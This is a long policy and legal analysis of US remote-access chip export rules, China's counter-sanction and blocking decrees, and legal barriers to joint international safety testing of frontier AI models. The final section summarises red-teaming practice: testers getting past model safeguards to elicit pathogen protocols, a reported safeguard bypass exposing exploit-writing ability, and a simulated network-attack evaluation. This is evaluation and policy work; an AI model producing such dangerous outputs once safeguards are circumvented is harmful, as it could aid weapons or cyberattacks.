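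By 2026 the practice had become a political scandal. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, described Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as chief executive in November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, and the new rule followed within days.

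The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Its main provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to have a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Computing power is significant if it totals more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS considers applications case by case.

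"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot escape the rule by not asking questions. BIS expects data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers.

Section 744.24 attaches a condition to chips that were already subject to the EAR, and the condition continues to apply after delivery. It does not declare cloud computing to be an export. Suppose a data centre in Osaka buys 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese banks and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a company based in Shanghai. Although no chip has moved, the operator needs an American licence because the EAR treat a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a transfer. This applies whether the operator bought the chips from an American company or third-hand.

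The usual 25 per cent threshold for American content does not provide an exemption either. Morrison Foerster explains that the new control still applies to a covered US-origin chip after a foreign manufacturer has built it into a server.

BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", so operators cannot stay below the limit by dividing their chips between them. Sites count as linked if a network lets them operate as one system, pooling their resources, spreading work among themselves and keeping copies of each other's data. If the Osaka company rents the Chinese customer 400 H100s in Osaka and 400 at a linked site in Tokyo, the total is about 12.6 million TPP, and the company needs a licence.

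BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or videos on social networks, because it considers them less of a threat. BIS mentions no exception for safety research in its summary of the rule.

Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". An application still pending on that date would apparently not be enough. BIS is taking comments on the whole rule until 19 January.

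The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. A Singapore lab that buys its own chips would therefore need a licence even if it had no Chinese partner. BIS threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter export controls on countries that tolerate evasion.

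### What 760 chips can do

Nvidia's H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,800, so 760 of them come to just over the limit of 12,000,000. The H200 has more memory but the same TPP, so it also takes 760 H200s to exceed the limit. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them exceed the limit.

Evaluators seldom publish how much hardware they used, but model size gives a rough idea. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, fits on one server with eight H200s. Its developer reported training it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

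| Computing power | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One server of eight H200s, enough to run DeepSeek-V3 | about 126,000 | 1 per cent |
| 760 H100s | about 12 million | 100 per cent |
| The 2,048 H800s that trained DeepSeek-V3 | about 32 million | 270 per cent |

A Chinese safety team could therefore rent dozens of such servers in Osaka to run test questions through an open model and stay well below the limit. It would come close only if it trained a large model itself or ran an evaluation with thousands of AI agents at once.

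The result changes if the data centre's other Chinese customers count towards the same total. BIS's introduction to the rule is inconsistent, referring to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. Morrison Foerster uses the plural, and suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau from the rest. That suggestion makes most sense if all those customers count together.

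On that reading, three Chinese customers renting 300 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold, with a combined 14.2 million TPP, although each has less than 5 million. Whether the operator needs a licence to serve the safety team, with its one server, would then depend on who else rents there. An operator near the threshold would have good reason to turn the team away, because the team would bring in little revenue and might make a licence necessary. Until BIS settles the point, cautious operators will probably add up the computing power of all their Chinese customers.

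### The Entity List

The Entity List affects cooperation on safety more directly, because it includes Chinese organisations that do AI research. In January 2025, BIS added Zhipu, a Beijing developer, alleging that it had helped modernise China's military. Zhipu denied this. In March 2025, BIS added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute. Zhipu had signed the safety commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the academy had helped host a dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists on AI risk in March 2024.

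The licence requirement for these organisations covers even EAR99 items, such as unpublished American test software or technical data, and BIS will normally refuse a licence. The list does not forbid talking to them, reading their papers or using the models they release.

An American evaluator may download Zhipu's open weights, test them and publish the results. But if the tests uncover a dangerous flaw, the evaluator could need a licence to send Zhipu unpublished code that demonstrates it. This makes it easier for Americans to learn about risks in a Chinese model than to help fix them.

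A listing normally covers only the organisations it names. In September 2025 BIS issued an "affiliates rule" that extended listings to any company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties. According to the compliance firm Kharon, the stakes of different listed owners are added together, so the rule would cover a start-up in which one listed company holds 30 per cent and another 25 per cent. BIS also called a significant minority stake a warning sign that requires further checks.

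The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China, and has reportedly extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, a lab will have to investigate who owns its Chinese partner as well as check the partner's name against the list. A project that was lawful without a licence during the suspension could then need one, even if neither side has changed anything.

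### What Americans may do for a Chinese lab

BIS's first rule on advanced AI chips, in October 2022, also restricted certain activities of US persons, as Visual Compliance's *Recent Changes to Master List of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons* notes. These restrictions mainly stop Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. An American engineer may not service a machine at such a plant without a licence, even if every part of the machine is Japanese.

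No equivalent rule stops an American from working on AI models with Chinese colleagues. In May 2025, however, BIS warned that the older restrictions on weapons and military intelligence could cover someone who helps train a model for a Chinese party, if that person knows the model is meant for such a use. These restrictions should not cover an American who helps a Chinese university test whether a model deceives its users. Helping a partner with military ties improve a model's knowledge of pathogens would be riskier, even if the work is for a test.

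### Personal data and distillation

Researchers can use logs of real conversations to study how people misuse a model, but the logs may contain personal data. The Justice Department's bulk data rule, in force since April 2025, restricts giving China and five other countries access to large sets of sensitive data about Americans. It covers health or financial data on more than 10,000 people, fingerprints and other biometric identifiers from more than 1,000, and human genomes from more than 100. The rule applies even if the data is anonymised or encrypted.

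The rule forbids selling or licensing such data to Chinese recipients. It allows some employment, investment and supplier contracts that give them access if the American party follows required security measures. If a US developer licensed a million chat logs to a lab in Shanghai, and 20,000 of the users described their illnesses, the deal would probably be illegal. A smaller sample, or conversations invented by researchers, would avoid the problem. The rule exempts official US government business, including work under federal grants, so a government institute would have more freedom than a private lab.

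American developers also object to distillation, training one model on the answers of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil its Claude models. BIS named "algorithmic theft" among the dangers that justify the November rule, but the changes it summarised cover chips and computing power and do not restrict distillation.

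Under BIS's traditional view of remote software, a Chinese user who sends prompts to a model on an American server does not receive an export. Developers therefore rely largely on their terms of service and on closing suspicious accounts. These measures may also affect safety testers, who, like the users of suspicious accounts, send thousands of automated prompts and record the answers.

### The security case and its critics

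The argument for controlling remote access is that what a model can do does not depend on where its chips are. A ban on shipping H100s to Shanghai achieves little if a Shanghai company can rent the same chips in Malaysia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, that computing power could support models used to develop weapons of mass destruction, spy on computer networks or spread disinformation. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds that the rule brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

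The threshold fits its purpose fairly well, since it is likely to hinder training more than everyday use. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected companies and stay under the limit at all three. But training a large model on them together requires fast links between the sites, which might make them count as linked data centres. Answering users' questions is easier to split up because each server can do it alone.

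Many in Congress still think the controls are too weak. Representative John Moolenaar, who leads the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But the rule applies only when a chip is exported or its use changes abroad, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia appears to fall outside it.

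The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would extend export controls to some foreign access to computers inside the United States. Industry groups and foreign governments are wary of giving Washington such broad power over an international service, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports did not cover remote access. A data centre that challenges the legal basis of the November rule could quote him, although BIS can answer that it is still regulating the chips.

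Other critics find the policy inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that selling H200s to China gives Chinese developers more computing power for frontier models and makes enforcement harder. The government now considers licences for thousands of H200s in Beijing while requiring a licence for 760 in Osaka. It can reply that it reviews both case by case, but the Osaka requirement is harder to justify on security grounds while Beijing buyers can also seek licences.

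Morrison Foerster says that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments that served Chinese customers. Data centre operators who relied on the advice of 2009 and 2014 may now find that BIS regards some of their past business as unlawful.

Section 744.24 serves safety research poorly because its licence requirement depends mainly on where a customer is based. A Chinese company needs the same licence to rent 800 H100s whether it wants to train a model that resists misuse or build a cyberweapon, while a video app can rent any number to run its recommendations. BIS has therefore already accepted that some uses are safe enough to exempt, and it could add safety testing to those uses during the comment period if someone proposed a workable definition.

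China objected to the rule at once. On 17 November its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

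## China's export controls and its 2026 law against foreign jurisdiction

China's Commerce Ministry did not say on 17 November which countermeasures it had in mind. It could restrict what Americans get from China, using export controls that partly resemble the American ones. The Chinese government can also forbid people to obey the American rule. Export controls apply as soon as a lab seeks a controlled item from China. A blocking order or announcement takes effect only when a ministry names the foreign measure, and no ministry had publicly named a US control on AI or chips by early December 2026.

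### What may not leave China

China's Export Control Law of 2020 requires a licence to export listed dual-use goods, technology and services. Much like the American deemed-export rules, it also covers transfers within the country, so a Chinese company that supplies a controlled item to a foreigner counts as an exporter even if nothing crosses the border.

The Commerce Ministry also lists foreign organisations that may not receive dual-use items from China. *外国制裁に対する中国のカウンターアクション* (中川, 2026) counts 119 named between January 2025 and late June 2026, though the ministry has since suspended or removed some. In July 2026 the EU's latest sanctions over Russia named several Chinese companies, and the ministry listed 14 EU organisations about a day later. *China's Export Control and Counter-Sanctions Regime* (CTILS, 2026), by a lawyer at the Chinese firm AllBright, says recent announcements increasingly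 forbid anyone, in any country, to pass Chinese dual-use items on to a listed organisation. These bans resemble the American re-export controls that China objects to.

A separate catalogue lists technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing for a sale of TikTok's American business, China added several AI technologies to the group that needs a licence, including speech recognition and systems that recommend content by analysing users' data. The rules on technology exports cover transfers through technical cooperation as well as sales, so a joint research project could need a licence. Chinese developers publish the weights of many leading models, so the catalogue matters mainly for the technology they keep private.

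China's data laws may cover test records. Article 36 of the Data Security Law and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, both of 2021, forbid organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A foreign institute that only tests models is probably not a court or a law enforcement agency. But the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, belongs to the Commerce Department, as BIS does, so a Chinese developer would want to know whether its records could reach export control investigators.

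China also regulates personal data sent to any other foreign recipient. Since March 2024, most companies have been able to send ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people a year without a government assessment or a filed contract. This exemption does not cover health records or other sensitive data. A Shanghai developer could use it to share a modest sample of chat logs, but would have to leave out conversations where users describe their illnesses.

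### The 0.1 per cent rule for rare earths

On 9 October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. A foreign seller would need a Chinese licence for certain products made abroad if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. For example, a Japanese company selling €100,000 worth of magnets to a Korean factory would need a licence if the magnets contained €100 of Chinese dysprosium. The usual American threshold is 25 per cent, which would be €25,000 in this example.

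The ministry also claimed authority over some foreign products made with Chinese rare-earth technology, even if they contained no Chinese material. The United States claims similar authority over some foreign products made with American technology under its foreign direct product rule. The ministry planned to decide case by case whether to allow exports for use in making advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses.

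The rules for foreign-made products were due to start on 1 December 2025, but China suspended them in November as part of its trade truce with the United States. It has reportedly extended the suspension until 10 January 2027, when the American suspension of the affiliates rule also ends. If the rules return, they will affect AI mostly through the supply of hardware. They should not affect a foreign tester who only sends prompts to a Chinese model, because that involves no rare earths.

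### New limits on companies and travel

Decree 837, in force since 1 July 2026, regulates Chinese investment abroad. Article 13 forbids investors to export or use technology, services or data that China bans from export. For example, a founder who sets up a Singapore branch of a Beijing AI company may not transfer banned technology to it as part of the investment. Investors must also follow China's secrecy, data and export control rules before giving evidence to foreign courts or investigators.

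Since 15 September, Decree 841 has allowed the Commerce Ministry and other authorities to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they violate export control or technology-export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. CMS expects Chinese companies to become more cautious about technology deals as a result (*China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime*, 2026). A researcher presenting published work in Vancouver should not be affected, but a scientist who misjudges whether a joint project needs a licence now risks being barred from leaving China.

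### The order protecting five refineries

The Commerce Ministry's blocking rules of January 2021 cover foreign measures that stop Chinese people and companies from trading normally with third countries, as American secondary sanctions do. The ministry can issue an order forbidding compliance with such a measure and can warn or fine anyone who disobeys, though the rules set no amount for the fines. The ministry issued no such orders for more than five years.

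Between March 2025 and April 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned five Chinese refineries, accusing them of buying Iranian oil. It listed Hengli Petrochemical on 24 April (Geopolitechs, *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions*, 2026). Four days later, it warned that foreign banks handling the refineries' transactions could also face sanctions (CTILS, *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions*).

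On 2 May the Commerce Ministry issued its first blocking order, which forbids recognising, enforcing or complying with the sanctions on the five companies. According to Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026), the order binds Chinese citizens and companies, Chinese subsidiaries of foreign groups, and foreigners in China.

The order puts banks in the same position that EU law created for European companies over Iran. If Hengli asks an American bank's Shanghai subsidiary to make a payment, the bank faces American penalties for agreeing and Chinese penalties for refusing because of the sanctions. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* suggests that the bank can ask the Commerce Ministry for an exemption or the US Treasury for a licence.

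Little is publicly known about how banks and traders responded. A bank could quietly drop a refinery and give a commercial reason, as companies leaving Iran could. The pressure on banks may also have eased. President Trump indicated after visiting China in May that he was considering lifting the sanctions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026). In late June a Shenzhen government bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), reported that the United States had temporarily lifted its sanctions on Iranian oil.

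### Lawsuits that need no blocking order

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 covers "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and organisations. Article 12 lets them sue anyone who carries out such a measure, even if no ministry has named the measure first.

A Hong Kong company won such a case against a Singaporean shipping line. The line had refused to deliver goods worth 4.99 million yuan because of foreign sanctions on the Chinese company that sent them, and had shipped them back to Shanghai. The contract was under Singaporean law, but the Shanghai Maritime Court held that the parties could not exclude the Chinese statute by agreement, and ordered the line to pay compensation. China's Supreme People's Court published the case in June 2026 as an example for other courts.

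Two pending cases concern American banks. In July 2023 Haiyue, a Chinese state-controlled company, sent about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil trader through two banks in the United States. The money never arrived. The Treasury later sanctioned the trader for alleged links to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the banks told Haiyue they had frozen the money or released it to the Treasury. Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in February and March 2026, before the blocking order. The United States had not sanctioned Haiyue.

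These cases matter for AI labs because many labs follow the American Entity List. If a foreign lab stopped work for a Chinese partner because of the list, the partner could argue that the lab had carried out a discriminatory measure. The partner would still have to persuade a Chinese court that it had suffered a loss, and a judgment would most affect a lab with assets in China.

The government can also act under this law against people who help make or implement discriminatory measures. The penalties can extend to their spouses and immediate family, and to organisations they run (National People's Congress Standing Committee, *中华人民共和国反外国制裁法*, 2021). 中川 cites a count of 153 people and organisations listed between December 2022 and June 2026.

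In August 2026 the Commerce Ministry took action against the American company Compliance Testing for helping with the US communications regulator's measures against Chinese companies. It also listed six American organisations for helping with US measures on forced labour in Xinjiang. People and organisations in China may no longer do business or cooperate with any of the seven. An AI evaluator whose reports helped Washington restrict a Chinese model might face the same treatment.

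### Decree 835 from identification to penalties

Premier Li Qiang's decree is dated 7 April 2026, but its 20 articles took effect when the government published it on 13 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). Some law firms give 7 April as the effective date, but the difference matters little in practice because the government first used the decree in May.

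The Ministry of Justice decides, together with other departments, whether a foreign measure is improper. It may investigate and consult foreign governments, and anyone concerned may ask it to examine a measure. Under Article 6, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*, it must consider four things:

- whether the measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations
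- whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct it regulates
- whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms the rights of Chinese citizens or organisations
- "other relevant factors"

The second factor resembles the test in international law. The third concerns China's own interests, and almost any foreign control on a Chinese company could satisfy it. The decree does not rank the factors or require all of them.

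Suppose the United States demanded training records that a Chinese AI developer keeps with a cloud company in Shanghai. If the Ministry of Justice announced that the demand was improper, nobody could carry it out or help to do so, and the cloud company would have to refuse. (Article 6 does not expressly limit this duty to measures that the ministry has announced, but Chinese and foreign lawyers generally treat identification as the trigger.)

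If the cloud company handed over the records anyway, the developer could sue it in a Chinese court under Article 14 to stop the transfer and recover its losses. Officials could inspect the company's offices, copy its files, interview its managers and order it to correct its conduct. The Ministry of Justice could also issue the company a prohibition order.

Disobeying that order would bring the heaviest penalties. Under Article 17 the government can fine the company, exclude it from public contracts, restrict its foreign trade and data transfers, and stop people from entering or leaving China. Prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct is a crime under another law.

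A prohibition order could also help a company in the United States, because it comes closer than a public announcement to what the American defence of foreign compulsion requires.

The decree also creates a Malicious Entity List for foreign organisations and individuals that promote or help implement improper measures. The government can bar those listed from China, freeze their Chinese assets, and forbid Chinese people to send them data or cooperate with them. It can do the same to organisations they control or help run.

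In CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office expect the list to include mainly foreign politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers, and generally not companies. The decree does not limit the list that way. If the lawyers are right, AI policy groups that campaign for tighter chip controls face a greater risk than labs that merely comply with them.

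### Whom the decree binds and who may ask permission

Article 6 of the decree applies to any "organization or individual". *中国关于不当域外管辖的规定* (郑, 应 and colleagues, 2026) says this includes people outside China who carry out an improper measure. Debevoise says only that the decree "arguably" applies abroad. China can act against a Toronto lab's staff in Beijing, its Chinese bank account or its access to Chinese partners, though it cannot inspect the lab's office in Toronto. The decree does not apply in Hong Kong or Macau so far, according to Morrison Foerster's *China Issues New Regulations Countering Foreign States’ Extraterritorial Restrictive Measures*.

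Chinese citizens and organisations may ask the Ministry of Justice for permission to comply with an identified measure. They must explain why they need to comply and how far they want to. For example, the Shanghai cloud company could ask to release only part of the records. Article 6 does not extend this option to foreign organisations, so a foreign lab would probably have to apply through a Chinese subsidiary or partner. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* found no published example of how the ministry handles such applications.

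Article 4 also asserts China's own right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China. If another state claims authority over the same conduct, the two states may settle the matter by treaty, diplomacy or talks between their regulators. An agreement on AI testing could use that provision.

### How the rules fit together

Decree 834, dated 31 March 2026, protects China's supply chains. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) explains that foreign companies that disrupt supplies to Chinese companies, or cause them substantial harm through discriminatory measures, face investigation, trade restrictions and investment bans. In June the Commerce Ministry issued procedures for these investigations.

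A foreign supplier could therefore face legal consequences for cutting off a Chinese customer even if the Ministry of Justice never identified the American rule behind the decision. Decree 834 also allows action against people who break Chinese law by gathering information about supply chains in China. A foreign evaluator would have to consider this before asking a Chinese developer where it got its chips.

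| Law | What it counters | Does a ministry have to act first? | Main use by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 blocking rules | Foreign limits on Chinese trade with third countries | Yes, the Commerce Ministry | US sanctions on five refineries |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Discriminatory measures against Chinese parties | Not for a lawsuit | Damages suits and a list of foreign parties |
| Decree 834 | Disruption of Chinese supply chains | Yes, for countermeasures | Mainly new investigation procedures |
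| Decree 835 | Any improper foreign claim of jurisdiction | Yes, the Ministry of Justice, on the usual reading | Two EU subsidy investigations |

Decree 835 is broader than the 2021 rules, but Article 19 gives those rules priority when a foreign state restricts Chinese trade with third countries. The November 2026 rule restricts such trade when it requires a data centre in Osaka to get an American licence to serve a Shanghai company. China would therefore probably have to apply the 2021 rules to it first.

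An order like the one of 2 May would not suit that purpose well, because it would bind people in China, and the company most likely to obey the American rule is the data centre in Japan. The Shanghai customer might be able to sue the data centre in a Chinese court, but collecting damages would be hard if the data centre had no assets in China.

### Has China identified a US control on AI or chips?

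By early December 2026, the Ministry of Justice had announced two known findings under Decree 835. Both concerned investigations under the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which allows the European Commission to examine whether foreign subsidies distort competition in Europe. On 15 May the ministry objected to the Commission's investigation of Nuctech, a maker of security scanners. On 19 August it objected to the investigation of JD.com, an online retailer that wanted to buy a German electronics chain.

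The August finding objected to the Commission's demands for "extensive and unnecessary" information from inside China, but did not specify which demands. CMS points out that the finding did not challenge the Commission's right to review the deal. CMS found no public record of a prohibition order or an entry on the Malicious Entity List at that time.

Chinese officials have criticised American AI controls in similar language but have not taken the formal step. A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures and said it hoped to resolve the dispute through consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither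 statement forbids companies to obey the American rule.

In October, China's Commerce Ministry protested a US order that civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products, calling the ban discriminatory (闫, 2026, *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies*). Decree 835 would be an awkward basis for action against the ban because a government choosing its own software is not regulating conduct abroad.

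The two EU cases suggest that China's first target in American chip control might be demands for records held in China. If American officials enforcing the November rule demanded customers' ownership records or usage logs held there, those demands would look much like the ones the Ministry of Justice has already objected to.

### Restraint and discretion

Chinese officials present the decree as a defence against foreign interference. 玉渊谭天's *特殊时刻,两部反制新规全方位保护中国海外利益*, a Chinese commentary, explains why they wanted new tools, using the example of American threats to punish Chinese banks over Iranian oil. A Chinese company with lawful contracts in Iran can be hurt by a dispute between two other countries, and case-by-case talks do not solve that problem.

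The Global Law Office lawyers go further and call the decree restrained. They stress that the Ministry of Justice "may" announce a finding but need not, and that companies can seek permission to comply. In their reading, a company that ignores an announcement risks a lawsuit but faces no administrative penalty unless it also defies a prohibition order. The ministry has so far issued two narrow findings and no known prohibition orders, which supports their view.

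Foreign law firms worry more about how much the decree leaves to officials. Reed Smith finds that the phrase about other factors preserves "substantial administrative discretion". Roberts, Zhang and Ke (2026), in *China*, note that the government has not defined "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction" or issued guidelines. They add that companies have faced similar uncertainty under older Chinese rules. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* points out that Decree 835 does not name the American laws it covers. The EU blocking statute may be poorly enforced, but it lists the American laws it covers in an annex.

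The critics have the better argument about the text, because the restraint depends on choices officials can change. The government also does not control every consequence of an announcement, since a Chinese company can sue as soon as it suffers a loss. Both announcements took effect on the day the ministry published them. If the ministry identified an American chip control in the same way, complying with that control could become illegal under Chinese law the same day.

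## Testing a frontier model jointly across borders

US export law is the main legal obstacle to a joint evaluation, and it creates difficulties even among allies. Testers assessing biological-weapons risk try to get dangerous knowledge out of a model, and export law limits which foreigners may see it. No Chinese order yet forbids an institute from following US rules when it tests a model with foreign partners.

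### A Canadian tester in San Francisco

Evaluators ask a model to design pathogen sequences and write laboratory protocols, and record how they got past its safeguards. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) pointed out that the model's answers may be controlled technology. If a model explains an unpublished way to make ricin, and an American tester in San Francisco shows the answer to a Canadian colleague at the next desk, US law treats that as an export to Canada.

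The exclusion for published information is less help than it seems. Models learn largely from public text, but they can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. An answer to a single user is not a publication either. The Law Reform Institute put plain questions about military items to models from four leading US developers, and every model produced information in at least one category that would probably be controlled. Nobody built anything to check whether the answers were right. (The institute's president and managing director are two of the three authors of the biosecurity analysis, so the two pieces are not independent.)

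Two sets of rules may apply. The EAR cover unpublished know-how for producing dangerous pathogens and toxins. The stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers, cover agents designed or modified for military use.

Under the EAR, Americans may share certain biological technology without a licence with members of the Australia Group, a group of 43 that coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons materials. Another exception covers some foreign government agencies that work on biodefence with the United States or its allies. Under ITAR, almost any disclosure to a foreigner needs approval, and the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover biological agents. A developer could therefore show a British tester a ricin protocol without a licence, but would need State Department approval to discuss with the same tester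 how a model might help weaponise anthrax.

Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first authorisation takes a month or more, while developers want to finish an evaluation within weeks. Both agencies can also grant authorisations that last several years and cover repeated disclosures to named people. A company with a stable team can avoid much of the delay by getting one of these in advance. They are less useful if the company finds halfway through a test that it needs someone it hasn't named, such as a South African virologist.

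American testers also worry about the EAR, which forbid US persons to provide any service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should fall outside this ban, but they want BIS to confirm it, because a tester who misjudged the point could go to prison. They cite no case in which the government penalised an evaluator. The harm they describe is mostly caution and delay, and the best evidence for it comes from OpenAI.

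Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, listed export rules among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in a letter to the White House science office on 27 October 2025. He asked that BIS and the State Department give general authorisations for exports and deemed exports in safety work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, or confirm that companies did not need authorisation. Vetted staff could then do the work without waiting for individual licences. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the government's answer, and the same letter proposed shielding companies from state AI laws if they worked with CAISI, the US government's testing centre.

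Neither agency is known to have granted the request or issued the guidance Bloomfield and colleagues wanted. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead restricted foreigners' access to two models altogether.

### The Anthropic directive

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement applied worldwide and included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had bypassed the safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

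BIS often sends private letters of this kind, but they usually concern particular foreign customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The ban also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The whole directive ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

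Most outside testers of a closed model send it prompts through an application programming interface (API) while it runs on the developer's servers, and they never receive a copy. BIS has traditionally held that such remote use is not an export, but in June Commerce treated API access itself as a controlled release.

Whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the power to do so remains unsettled. Mayer Brown notes that the Remote Access Security Act, still before Congress at the time, would give BIS an authority it seemed to think it already had when it sent the letter. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on similar grounds. The November 2026 rule did not resolve this, because BIS says the rule's purpose is to deal with remote access to chips and servers. A developer can therefore let foreign testers use a model without a licence, but a private letter could end that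 access overnight.

The letter followed a report that researchers had found a weakness, as safety testers are supposed to do. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two theories on which officials might act. Under the first, they could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models do not. Under the second, they could restrict any model with a dangerous capability, even if rival models have it too. Anthropic relied on the first theory in its defence. Hoefer expects agencies to move towards the second because it is easier to administer.

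If they do, a joint test that finds a dangerous capability could trigger the control that ends foreign access to the model. CAISI already tests models before release, but Hoefer notes that no published standard links its findings to particular restrictions. Until one exists, a developer has some reason to keep foreign testers away from its most capable models.

Foreign testers can also lose access without a legal ban. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* summarises a Financial Times report that Anthropic released the model to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute, although comparable US organisations had received it. Anthropic gave no public explanation at the time. In April the institute had tested an earlier Mythos model, which was the first to complete its 32-step simulated network attack and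 succeeded in three of ten attempts. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes fears of a "protectionist" trend. But the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the evidence for a general policy is thin.

After an executive order of 2 June, the US government set up a voluntary review that gives it an early look at new frontier models. In *License to model* (2026), HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary, because the government can threaten export controls.

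### What governments have tested together

Despite these difficulties, allied governments have run several joint evaluations. In late 2024 the British and American institutes together tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before release. The tests covered the models' biological and cyber abilities, among other things. Both models were closed, and the developers gave the institutes access.

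A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

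Its first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of the model's general knowledge, multilingual performance and tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in how each institute ran a test could change the results.

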